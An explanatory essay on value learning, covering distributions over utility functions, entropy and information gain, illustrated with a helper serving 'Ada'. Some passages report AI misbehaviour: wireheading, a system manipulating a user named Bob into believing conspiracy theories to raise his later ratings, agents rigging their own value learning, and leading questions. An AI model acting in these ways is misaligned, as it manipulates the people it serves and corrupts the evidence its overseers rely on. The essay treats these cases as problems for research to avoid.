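# Measuring uncertainty about values as information, and leaving out preferences that never affect action

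## What does it mean to be uncertain about someone's values?

An agent faces value uncertainty when it has to choose for someone without knowing what that person wants. Researchers in decision theory and artificial intelligence usually model this by having the agent assign a probability to each set of preferences the person might have. Entropy, a measure from information theory, then describes how uncertain the agent is about which set is correct. But some sets differ only over matters that nobody can influence, and an agent could spend a long time telling them apart without ever acting differently. Whether a formal model may leave out such differences is partly a mathematical question and partly a philosophical one.

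### Utilities, rewards and policies

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Someone who gives tea 10 and coffee 0 prefers tea. The size of the gap matters as well as its direction, because most choices are gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Getting wet is worth 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome's probability as its weight:

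EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes would be ranked the same, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to decide what to do when the outcome is uncertain.

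There is an older dispute about what utility numbers measure. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to be pleasure or happiness, and the philosopher John Broome takes it to be objective goodness. Most decision theorists today take it to be preference, including preference between gambles. This view ties utility closely to choice, which makes it harder to apply to preferences that no choice could express.

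The Markov decision process is the standard model for a series of choices in which each leads on to the next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards), explains it with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The states are the situations the robot can be in, here a high or a low battery. The actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action, so a search on a high battery might leave the battery high seven times in ten. "Markov" means that those chances don't depend on anything earlier. A reward function gives each step a number, here 1 for every can and −3 whenever the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the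 robot. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a can two steps away counts for 0.81.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it may meet, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low", and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Return measures the value of a whole run of steps, as utility measures the value of a single outcome, so most statements about one can be restated in terms of the other.

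In this model, someone has already written down the reward function. Sutton and Barto warn that the rewards must truly indicate what the designer wants. This is easy enough for a robot that counts cans, but few people could write down everything they want from a helper.

### Probabilities over what a person wants

One response is to treat the function itself as an unknown. A candidate value function is any utility or reward function that the learner thinks may be the person's. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning use "value function" for expected return, which is a different thing.) Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave an early statement of this idea for artificial agents. His complaint against plain reinforcement learning was that an agent built to maximise reward may end up pursuing the reward at the expense of what its designers value. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a reference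 entry on a forum where people discuss AI alignment, quotes his alternative. The agent gets "a pool of possible utility functions" in place of a single one, and a probability for each function that depends on everything the agent has done and observed so far. It then scores an action by averaging over the pool:

score(action) = Σ P(U | history) × (expected U if the agent takes the action)

Others had put probabilities on such functions before Dewey. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers probable reward functions from behaviour, goes back at least to a 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir. *Agents and Devices* (2018) adapts their method to estimate how probable it is that a system is pursuing a goal at all.

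Later versions differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it comes from rewards. A chess program, for example, may not know at first which positions have high utility. It starts with a prior, the distribution it holds before seeing any evidence, and treats each reward as evidence about the true utility function. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* is more general. It assumes a finite set of candidate reward functions and defines a learning process as any rule that turns a history of actions and observations into a distribution over that set, whether the learner asks questions or just watches. The idea also appears in assistance games, in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) updates its beliefs about the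 person's goal after each of the person's actions. Because both players know the robot's prior, the person can work out what the robot currently believes and take that into account when acting.

For years these games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400. Their assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without having seen the plan. No computer could list that many goals, so a neural network learns to predict the rewards and the person's next actions, and the assistant uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated partner, the assistant cut the number of blocks the partner had to place or break from about 200 to 158, and it built 27 per cent of the goal structure itself. Tests with real players also showed a significant saving. So an assistant can act under uncertainty about a goal in games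 far larger than the early ones, though house plans are still much more clearly defined than a person's values.

### Ada's eight candidates

Suppose a helper works for Ada and does not know three of her preferences. She prefers either tea or coffee, and getting the right one is worth 10 points to her. She prefers the window either open or shut, which is worth 1 point. She also prefers that a certain unreachable galaxy contain either an even or an odd number of stars, and a match there is worth 100 points. The helper considers the two options equally likely in each case. The three preferences are independent, so learning one would not change the odds on the others. Neither Ada nor the helper can change the number of stars.

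There are eight (2 × 2 × 2) candidate value functions, and each starts with probability 1/8. The last column of the table shows the probabilities after a hint has made the helper 80 per cent confident that the person prefers tea.

| Drink (10) | Window (1) | Stars (100) | At the start | With tea at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | open | even | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| tea | open | odd | 0.125 | 0.20 |
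| tea | shut | even | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| tea | shut | odd | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| coffee | open | even | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| coffee | open | odd | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| coffee | shut | even | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| coffee | shut | odd | 0.125 | 0.05 |

Before the hint, the helper has no evidence about Ada's preferences. Either drink has an expected value of 5 points, and either position of the window has 0.5. Whatever the number of stars is, Ada's preference matches it with probability one half, which adds 50, so every option comes to 55.5. After the hint, tea comes to 8 + 0.5 + 50 = 58.5 and coffee to 2 + 0.5 + 50 = 52.5, so the helper should make tea. It doesn't need to know which of the eight functions is Ada's to make this choice, because it needs only the mixture, the probability-weighted average of all the candidates.

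The averaging depends on a common scale, which the example simply assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if utility is only a measure of preference, nothing entitles us to treat Alice's 10 as equal to Bob's 10. The same problem can arise between two candidates for one person's values. If every number in one candidate is multiplied by a thousand, that candidate on its own still leads to the same choices, but it now dominates the average. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* addresses this problem by looking for a rule that turns an agent's options and its distribution over candidates into a single set of preferences to act on. In Ada's case the stakes are 10, 1 and 100 under all eight candidates, so the problem does not arise.

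### Facts, other people's values and one's own

The walker with the umbrella doesn't know a fact that determines which outcome an act will bring, while Ada's helper doesn't know how good the outcomes are. A helper may be sure that Ada wants tea but not know which tin it is in, or may know what is in every tin but not what Ada wants. Both kinds of uncertainty can apply to the same object, as in the example of the stars. An exact count would settle whether their number is even but wouldn't reveal Ada's preference, while talking to Ada would reveal her preference but not whether the number is even.

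Mathematically, the distinction between uncertainty about values and uncertainty about facts is less sharp than this suggests, since what Ada values is itself a fact about Ada. Laidlaw and colleagues rely on an earlier result by Shah and others: if the person follows a fixed policy, the assistant's problem is equivalent to a Markov decision process in which the assistant cannot see the whole state. The person's values become one more hidden part of that state. They still differ from other facts in that nobody can observe them directly, so the assistant has to infer them from what the person says and does. A person who drinks coffee every morning may love coffee or may have run out of tea, so the assistant needs some assumption about how values affect behaviour.

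People can also be ignorant of their own values. Suppose Ada has never tasted coffee. Observing her own habits will tell her little about whether she likes it, so she will have to taste it, imagine it, or think about what she likes in tea. Her uncertainty can be modelled in the same way as a helper's uncertainty about her. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives an agent a probability distribution over its own possible utility functions and assumes, for simplicity, that no evidence changes it. Interpreting this distribution is harder, because Ada can correct a helper that is wrong about her, but it is less clear what could correct Ada. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) treats values as something an agent refines rather than discovers. Inner conflict is different from ignorance. If Ada knows that she wants both to be alert and to sleep well, she is torn about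 coffee without being ignorant of anything, and it would misdescribe her to say that she wants coffee with probability one half.

### What a fixed unknown function assumes

A distribution over candidates presupposes that there is a true one and that it is on the list, since a candidate that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the learner observes. In the simplest models, the true function also stays fixed, and the learner's behaviour can reveal it but not change it. These assumptions seem harmless over a single morning with Ada. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is false to assume people's preferences are fixed in general, because they change, and dealing with an AI system may be one of the things that changes them.

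Changes in a person's preferences do not by themselves prevent an assistant from learning to help. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an assistant that plays many rounds with a person whose preference may be different in every round. They give learning methods for both players that, over a long enough game, earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best pair of policies would have earned with hindsight. The proof requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. They also prove that if preferences can react to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn.

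The problem is more serious when the learner itself influences the person's values. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes them, he rates each further showing at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it, will convert him whenever there are more than two steps, because the later ratings outweigh the first. It makes no sense to wait for evidence about which reward function is really Bob's, since the system's own actions determine the answer.

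An agent can go wrong in a similar way when it scores itself by whichever function it ends up believing in. Suppose one course of action earns 10 points under candidate function A and 1 under candidate B, and leaves the agent undecided between them, so its score is the average, 5.5. A second course earns 9 under A and 0 under B, but it produces evidence that makes the agent certain of A, so its score is 9. The agent prefers the second course even though it is worse whichever candidate is true. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls learning processes that an agent can steer this way riggable, and shows that they can lead an agent to act in ways that are certain to lose reward under every candidate function. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when agents that learn values have this sort of incentive and describes an "indifferent" agent that lacks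 it.

If the true function is fixed and the learner cannot influence it, rigging cannot occur in the model, and "how much the learner does not know" has a plain meaning because there is a definite answer to learn. Ada's example satisfies this assumption, since one of the eight functions is hers and nothing the helper does will change which one.

Even so, some gaps in a helper's knowledge matter more than others. The Minecraft assistant could dig out a foundation while knowing very little about the finished house, but it needed quite specific knowledge to add the last decorations. The contrast is starker with Ada. The helper knows equally little about each of her three preferences, but the one worth by far the most points concerns something that neither of them can affect. We should therefore ask both how much the helper doesn't know and how much of that could ever matter to a choice.

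## How does entropy put a number on this uncertainty?

Ada's helper starts with eight candidate value functions and no reason to favour any of them. Entropy turns this state of knowledge into a number of bits. One bit is the uncertainty that a yes-or-no question removes when both answers are equally likely. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced the measure for telegraphs and telephones, and defined the entropy of a set of probabilities as

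H = −Σ p × log2 p

The sum runs over all the possibilities, and log2 p is the power of 2 that gives p, so log2(1/8) is −3. Each of Ada's eight candidates has probability 1/8 and contributes 1/8 × 3 to the total, which is therefore 3 bits, one for each preference. Three yes-or-no questions would also be enough to find her value function. They would ask whether she prefers tea, an open window and an even number of stars, and each answer would halve the list, from eight to four to two to one.

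The formula works for any set of possibilities, including possible values. *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the entropy of an agent's distribution over utility functions a natural measure of its uncertainty. Some learning systems try to reduce this entropy. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that doesn't know how good or bad it is to step on mud, water or lava, and finds out by watching an expert cross a grid. When the aim is to learn the rewards themselves, the agent asks for the demonstrations it expects to leave the least entropy in its distribution over reward functions.

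### Unequal probabilities

Suppose a hint makes the helper 90 per cent confident that Ada prefers tea. The drink now contributes

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

because −log2 0.9 is 0.152 and −log2 0.1 is 3.322. The window and the stars still contribute one bit each, so the total falls from 3 bits to 2.469.

| Probability of tea | Bits for the drink | Bits for all three preferences |
|---|---|---|
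| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 2.722 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 2.469 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 2.081 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

The helper would still have to ask Ada one whole question to be certain about her drink, but it can average less than one question per person when it asks about several people together. Suppose it looks after two people, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of preferring tea, and can ask a friend who knows them both. It first asks whether both want tea, and 81 per cent of the time the answer is yes and it can stop. Otherwise it asks whether only the second person wants coffee, and if not, whether only the first does. On average this takes 1.29 questions for the two people, or 0.645 each. With larger groups, the average can come as close to 0.469 as we like, but never below it. Longpré, Kosheleva and Kreinovich (2016), in *How to Estimate Amount of Useful Information, in Particular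 Under Imprecise Probability*, derive Shannon's formula this way, by counting the yes-or-no questions needed to sort out a long run of similar cases and dividing by the number of cases.

### Why the formula has a logarithm

The number of possibilities multiplies when we combine independent preferences. Two drinks and two window positions make four combinations, and adding a two-way preference about the stars makes eight. But it seems natural to say that a helper who is missing three such preferences is three times as ignorant as a helper who is missing only one. Taking the logarithm of the number of possibilities gives this result, because it turns multiplication into addition. In Shannon's example, two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, although the number of patterns that two cards can carry is the square of the number for one.

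The same reasoning covers unequal probabilities. If drink and window are independent, the probability of "tea and open" is P(tea) × P(open), whose logarithm is log2 P(tea) + log2 P(open). Averaging these logarithms over all the combinations, weighted by probability, and reversing the sign gives the entropy of the drink plus the entropy of the window.

When two preferences are related, their joint uncertainty is less than the sum of their separate uncertainties. Suppose that 90 per cent of tea drinkers like the window open and 90 per cent of coffee drinkers like it shut. The helper starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the drink, but once it knows the drink, only 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the window remain. The total is 1.469 bits, instead of the 2 bits it would be if the preferences were unrelated. Shannon proved that the joint uncertainty can never be more than the sum of the separate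 uncertainties.

He also showed that only −K Σ p log p, where the constant K sets the unit, meets three requirements. The measure must vary continuously with the probabilities, and it must rise with the number of possibilities when all are equally likely. It must also give the same total whether we settle a matter in one step or in stages, with each later stage weighted by the chance of reaching it. Simpler measures, such as the probability that the helper's best guess is wrong, fail the last requirement. That probability is 7/8 for the whole value function, but if the helper settles the three preferences one at a time, it is 1/2 at each stage, which adds up to 1.5.

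Shannon didn't rely much on this theorem. He wrote that it lent some plausibility to his definition, but that the real justification would lie in the definition's implications. For engineers, those implications were results about how many symbols per second a channel can carry. A helper that wants to serve Ada needs the measure for a different purpose, so the measure's success in telephony doesn't show that it will work well here.

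### Certainty, behaviour and length

Entropy depends only on the helper's probabilities, which may be badly wrong. If the helper is certain Ada wants coffee but she actually wants tea, its entropy about her drink is zero. Leaving candidates off the list can also make entropy too low. If the helper never considered that Ada might care about the window, it would have 2 bits of entropy instead of 3, but it would know no more about her.

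The amount of entropy also doesn't determine what the helper does. A helper that is sure Ada gives both drinks 5 points has zero bits of entropy. One that thinks it equally likely that she gives tea 10 and coffee 0, or the reverse, has one bit. But each drink has an expected value of 5 under both mixtures, so neither helper has a reason to make one drink rather than the other. michaelcohen makes the general point that an agent that expects no future observation to change its beliefs will act as though the mixture were its utility function, however uncertain it is. The two helpers could behave differently only if one of them expected that it might learn something.

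Entropy is also different from the number of bits it takes to write a value function down. Kolmogorov complexity measures that, as the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given object. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the two measures can be far apart. A source that can send only two messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, but each message may be arbitrarily long and intricate.

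Suppose Ada hands the helper a thousand pages of household rules, and the helper has no doubt that they are hers. Her values take millions of bits to write down, but the helper's entropy about them is zero. If it finds two such books and can't tell which is Ada's, its entropy is one bit. Her preference about the stars takes only two words to state ("even stars" or "odd stars"), but the helper is completely ignorant of it. So showing that human values are complicated does not show that a machine must be uncertain about them, and a machine may be uncertain about simple values.

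According to Grünwald and Vitányi, the expected Kolmogorov complexity of an outcome does equal the entropy of the source, apart from an allowance for describing the source. With two books of a thousand pages each, this allowance accounts for nearly all of the description's length, because describing the source means including both books.

The word "bits" has another use in discussions of utility. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, johnswentworth (2021) turns a utility function into a code that gives short descriptions to good states of the world and long ones to bad states. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising expected description length. These bits measure how far the world is from what the agent wants, rather than uncertainty about its values, because the agent fully knows its utility function.

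### How the candidates are listed

Take the candidate "tea, open, even" and split it into two. One version keeps the numbers as they were, and the other adds 7 points to every outcome. The extra points are the same whatever anyone does, so the two versions agree about every choice. If each receives half of the original probability, the list has seven candidates at 1/8 and two at 1/16, and the entropy is

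7 × (1/8) × 3 + 2 × (1/16) × 4 = 3.125 bits

Splitting one candidate in two has added an eighth of a bit to the helper's uncertainty, though Ada is no harder to serve. The increase follows from Shannon's rule about stages, because the helper now has a 1-in-8 chance of facing one more even choice. Splitting all eight candidates this way gives 4 bits, making 1,024 versions of each gives 13, and adding more versions can raise the total without limit.

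A split can do more damage if the helper gives every item on the list the same probability. With nine candidates at 1/9 each, five of which favour tea, the helper now assigns probability 5/9 to Ada preferring tea and makes it for her, so a duplicate has changed its choice. The duplicates are harmless only if they share the original's probability, and the helper can't ensure this without noticing that they are duplicates.

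The problem arises in practice because robots usually learn a reward function as a list of numerical parameters. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, observe that many settings of these parameters can lead to the same best course of action. A robot that chooses its questions to reduce entropy over the parameters may therefore ask a person about distinctions that will never affect what it does. One could merge these settings before counting them, but would first have to decide which differences are safe to ignore.

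### Stakes

Drink, window and stars each contribute one bit, although they are worth 10, 1 and 100 points. The drink would still contribute one bit if Ada cared a thousand times more about it, because the formula uses only probabilities. Shannon acknowledged a similar limitation when he wrote that messages often have meaning, but that the meaning is irrelevant to the engineering problem of sending them.

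Longpré and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a leak of private salaries. Leaking the leading digits reveals roughly what each person earns, which is a serious breach of privacy, while leaking only the cents does little harm. Yet a digit whose ten values are equally likely carries about 3.3 bits wherever it appears in the number. They therefore include the utility function in the formula, so that uncertainty about something counts for less when the utility barely depends on it.

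Ellis and colleagues find the same fault in robotics. A parameter that matters to only a few of the robot's possible movements contributes to entropy in the same way as one that matters to nearly all of them. They instead had the robot choose questions that would make the remaining candidates agree on what the designer cares about, such as how they rank movements. In tests with simulated robots and with text, this did up to 85 per cent better than the usual entropy-based method at learning rewards that carried over to a new setting. This shows that the choice of measure can hurt performance in practice.

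A learner can also know the direction of a preference but be uncertain about its strength. Bajgar and colleagues note that once a learner knows one action is worse than another in some situation, it may not need to find out how much worse. The helper might be sure that Ada prefers tea without knowing whether the difference is worth 2 points or 20. Entropy remains, but if the only choice is between tea and coffee, learning the size of the difference would not change what the helper does. It would matter if the tea had a drawback, such as a ten-minute wait.

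### Strengths on a continuous scale

A preference can have any strength, not just 2 points or 20. Suppose the helper knows that Ada prefers tea by somewhere between 0 and 8 points and considers every value in between equally likely. There are now infinitely many candidates, and the sum in Shannon's formula no longer works as it stands. We can approximate it by cutting an interval of width w into small steps of width δ. There are w/δ steps, each with probability δ/w, so

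H = log2(w/δ) = log2 w − log2 δ

With w = 8 and steps of one point this gives 3 bits. Half-point steps give 4 bits and quarter-point steps give 5. Each time we halve the steps we add a bit, and this never stops, because it takes infinitely many yes-or-no answers to fix a number exactly. But the term −log2 δ depends only on how finely we chose to cut the interval, so the usual practice is to drop it. What remains is the differential entropy. For a probability density p(u), it is

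h = −∫ p(u) log2 p(u) du

A uniform distribution has density 1/w throughout the interval. The logarithm is therefore the same everywhere, −log2(1/w) = log2 w, and so is its average:

h = log2 w

For Ada's tea this is again 3 bits, but the number no longer means what it did for a list of eight candidates. Ordinary entropy reaches zero only when one possibility is certain. Differential entropy is zero once the helper narrows the strength down to an interval one point wide, even though the helper still doesn't know the exact strength. An interval a quarter of a point wide gives −2 bits. *Redefinition of the Boltzmann-Gibbs-Shannon Entropy in Systems with Continuous States* (2020) notes that entropy over continuous states has no lower bound.

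Differential entropy also depends on the unit. Suppose we multiply all of Ada's utilities by 1,000 under every candidate. No choice changes, and the helper knows no more or less than before. But the interval is now 8,000 wide, and its differential entropy is about 12.97 bits, because changing the unit added log2 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. Relabelling can also stretch the scale unevenly. If the helper recorded the square of the strength, the same knowledge would come to about 5.56 bits. Shannon explained that differential entropy measures randomness relative to a coordinate system. Engineers can at least agree to measure in volts, but utility has no natural unit, so it means little to say that a helper is 3 bits uncertain about how much Ada likes tea.

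### Measuring changes in uncertainty

The way out is to compare two states of knowledge. Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution p is from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p × log2(p/q)

For continuous values, an integral over densities replaces the sum. QuantEcon's *Etymology of Entropy* gives its basic properties: it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. (Shannon used the phrase "relative entropy" for something different, the ratio of a source's entropy to the highest it could have.)

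Suppose a conversation with Ada narrows the helper's belief about the strength of her preference from an interval 8 points wide to one 2 points wide. The density inside the smaller interval rises from 1/8 to 1/2, a ratio of 4, so the relative entropy of the new belief p with respect to the old belief q is log2 4, or 2 bits. If we multiply all the utilities by 1,000, the densities become 1/8,000 and 1/2,000, and their ratio is still 4. Squaring the strength would also leave the ratio unchanged, because it would change both densities by the same factor at each point.

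Relative entropy is also unaffected by duplicates, provided they split the original candidate's probability between them and the evidence doesn't favour one over the other. When the helper learns that Ada prefers tea, the probability of every tea candidate doubles, and the relative entropy is 1 bit whether the list has eight candidates or the nine we had after splitting "tea, open, even".

The fall in entropy is less stable. With eight candidates, entropy falls by 1 bit, from 3 to 2, for either answer. With nine, it falls by 0.875 bits if Ada answers tea, which leaves the duplicates on the list, and by 1.125 bits if she answers coffee, which removes both. The average over the two answers, which is the mutual information between Ada's answer and her values, is still 1 bit. So the list may affect how much entropy a particular answer removes, even where it doesn't affect the expected amount.

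For continuous values, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Differential entropy* gives a formula that makes it clear why mutual information doesn't depend on the unit. If V stands for the person's values and X for the observation,

I(V; X) = h(V) + h(X) − h(V, X)

Multiplying the utilities by 1,000 adds 9.97 bits to h(V) and the same 9.97 bits to h(V, X), so the change cancels.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) rely on this property in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their uncertainty is about how an environment works rather than about anyone's values, but the arithmetic is the same. They begin with a uniform distribution over all possible environments with n states and m actions, a space of volume W. Its differential entropy is log2 W, which depends on the coordinates. They then calculate how much one learns about the environment by learning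 which policy is optimal in it. There are m^n possible policies, and each is optimal in an equal share of the space, so learning the optimal policy narrows the space to a region of volume W/m^n. The difference between the two entropies is n log2 m bits, which does not depend on W. With three states and two actions, the optimal policy carries 3 bits of information about the environment.

A helper can therefore calculate how many bits it expects to gain from a question without first choosing a unit for utility. To give an absolute amount of uncertainty about continuous values, however, it must measure against a reference distribution, and the choice of that distribution is as arbitrary as the choice of unit. Systems that learn from people's preferences often choose their questions by expected information gain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026)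 traces this practice to work on the design of experiments by Lindley in 1956 and MacKay in 1992.

But relative entropy and mutual information, like entropy, depend only on probabilities, so they don't measure what is at stake. If Ada told the helper whether she prefers an even or an odd number of stars, it would gain one bit, the same as if she told it which drink to make.

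## When has a learner gained information about values?

A helper that asks Ada which drink she prefers expects to be less uncertain afterwards. The expected information gain is its entropy now minus the entropy it expects to have once it has heard her answer. If V is Ada's value function and X is what the helper observes,

I(V; X) = H(V) − Σ P(x) × H(V | x)

H(V | x) is the entropy that remains after an observation x, and the sum averages this over the observations the helper might make. Subtracting that average from the initial entropy H(V) gives the mutual information between her values and the observation, which is 1 bit for a truthful answer about her drink.

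Mutual information is symmetrical, so we can also calculate it starting from the observation:

I(V; X) = H(X) − Σ P(v) × H(X | v)

H(X) is the helper's uncertainty about what Ada will say. H(X | v) is the uncertainty it would still have about her answer if it knew her value function was v. Both formulas are rearrangements of H(V) + H(X) − H(V, X).

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to choose questions for a language model to ask. In one example, the model must guess the identity of a famous man born in the twentieth century. Asking whether he is European has an expected gain of 0.80 bits, because the answer is hard to predict (0.97 bits of uncertainty) but would be fairly clear to anyone who knew his name (0.17 bits). Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has an expected gain of only 0.01 bits, because the answer is almost as hard to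 predict (0.89 bits) but knowing his name would hardly help (0.88 bits). Similarly, someone's favourite ice cream may be impossible to guess and still reveal nothing about their taste in films.

### From values to choices

Both formulas require P(x | v), the probability of each observation under each candidate value function, so the helper needs a model of how Ada's values lead to her choices. The helper updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's probability by P(x | v) and rescaling so that the total is 1. If every candidate makes the observation equally likely, the probabilities don't change.

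The simplest model is that she always takes what she prefers, but people make mistakes. Roboticists and AI researchers often assume a noisily rational chooser instead, also known as a Boltzmann chooser, who usually picks the better option and slips more often when the options are close. With a number β for how reliable the person is, the probability of choosing option k is

P(k) = exp(β × U(k)) / Σ exp(β × U(j))

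where the sum runs over all the options j. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use this rule with β left out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

Ada values one drink, tea or coffee, 10 points more than the other. If she picks her preferred drink 90 per cent of the time, β is about 0.22. The helper starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which drink she prefers. After seeing her choose, the helper is 90 per cent confident that she prefers the drink she took, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. One choice therefore gives the helper 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about her preference.

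With the same β, Ada puts the window where she wants it only 55.5 per cent of the time, because that position is worth just one point more to her than the alternative. The helper was as uncertain about her preference for the window as about her preference for the drink, but watching her teaches it far less about the window.

| How often Ada picks what she prefers | Bits from one choice |
|---|---|
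| 50% | 0 |
| 55.5% (the window) | 0.009 |
| 75% | 0.189 |
| 90% (the drink) | 0.531 |
| 100% | 1 |

The helper would have to watch at least 62 window choices to expect as much information as it gets from one choice of drink. So under this model, strong preferences are easier to learn than weak ones, provided they affect a choice at all. (The stars add the same amount to both drinks, so they cancel out of the formula, and some other differences in values leave no trace in behaviour either.)

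An irrational choice can also be informative. If Ada took the drink she liked less 90 per cent of the time, and the helper knew this, each choice would still yield 0.531 bits. How much the helper learns depends on how strongly Ada's values affect her choices and whether the helper knows what that effect is.

### When learning raises entropy

Suppose Ada takes tea on the first morning, so that the helper is now 90 per cent sure she prefers it. If her slips on different mornings are independent, the second morning can go two ways:

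| Ada takes | Probability | New probability that she prefers tea | New entropy | Relative entropy of the new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.095 bits | 0.096 bits |
| coffee | 0.18 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.737 bits |

The helper expects to have 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits of uncertainty left. It has 0.469 bits now, so it expects to gain 0.211 bits. This is less than the 0.531 bits it gained from the first morning, because it can already guess what she will do. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes that the gain tends to shrink as a robot learns, and that a choice between two options can never yield more than 1 bit.

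If Ada takes coffee, however, the helper is back to fifty-fifty and its entropy has more than doubled. It would be odd to call this a loss of information, since the helper has now seen two choices instead of one. Its beliefs are even again because the two choices cancel out. Relative entropy describes this better. It measures how far the helper's beliefs move, which is 0.737 bits if she takes coffee and only 0.096 if she takes tea. Averaged over both outcomes, the movement is 0.211 bits, the same as the expected fall in entropy.

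An observation can thus be informative without making the learner more certain or more accurate. If Ada prefers tea, choosing coffee was a slip, and seeing it moved the helper away from the truth. Mutual information is never negative, but it is an average over such cases, so a single morning's observation can still leave the helper less certain or less accurate.

### Questions worth asking

A learner that asks about whatever it is most unsure of can end up asking questions that people can't reliably answer. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot is learning how fast someone would like it to move, and it starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. A popular method called volume removal picks the question expected to rule out the most candidates. With this method, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct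 answer would halve the range, but few people could tell the two movements apart.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. The robot can't predict the answer, but neither could anyone who knew the person's preferences perfectly. H(X) and H(X | v) are both 1 bit, so the information gain is zero. Choosing questions by information gain instead favours those that the robot can't answer but the person can. In simulations and a user study, this produced easier questions and faster learning than volume removal.

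*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) subtracts the noise in people's answers for the same reason, although there the person chooses between reward functions instead of movements. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also models what the person pays attention to. It replaces the single β with one number for each feature of a movement, and the robot sets these numbers separately for each question. Suppose Ada must choose between two rooms, one with tea and an open window and the other with coffee and a shut window. If she looks only at the drinks, her choice gives no information about whether she prefers the window open, and a helper that assumes she considered both will wrongly treat her choice as evidence about the window.

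All these methods measure information about the reward function in bits, but Ellis and colleagues objected that some bits are more useful to the robot than others.

### When the model is wrong

The helper calculates its expected gain from its own model of Ada, and that model may be wrong. Suppose the tins have lost their labels and Ada picks one at random each morning, while the helper still assumes she gets what she prefers 90 per cent of the time. Each cup of tea multiplies the helper's odds that she prefers tea by 9, and each cup of coffee divides them by 9. After 100 mornings, one drink will on average be about 8 cups ahead by chance. A lead of 8 cups gives odds of 9^8, or about 43 million to one. The helper's entropy has then fallen almost to zero, even though the mutual information between Ada's preference and her choices is zero.

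A learner may also fail to use the evidence it has. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models playing the guessing game often proposed answers that contradicted what they had already been told, and became confident too early. In tests with 100 animals, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 93 when a program chose questions by information gain and discarded guesses that didn't fit the earlier answers. When the program still chose questions by information gain but didn't discard those guesses, GPT-4o identified 25, fewer than the 45 it identified when the researchers simply told it to ask good questions.

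They also tried the method on film preferences, with five questions per user and 200 user profiles. Choosing questions by information gain led to better-rated recommendations than simple prompting, but choosing the least predictable question did not. However, the users were language models given a written description of someone's taste, and they also rated the films. Real people's answers may depend on their tastes in ways that are harder to model.

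### Leading questions

Now suppose the helper says, "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?", in a way that makes Ada answer "tea" whichever drink she prefers. That answer has probability 1 under both candidates, so H(X) is zero and the answer carries no information about her preference. If the helper understands the effect of its question, it will stay at fifty-fifty. But if it takes every answer at face value, it will become certain that she prefers tea, and its entropy about the drink will fall from 1 bit to zero.

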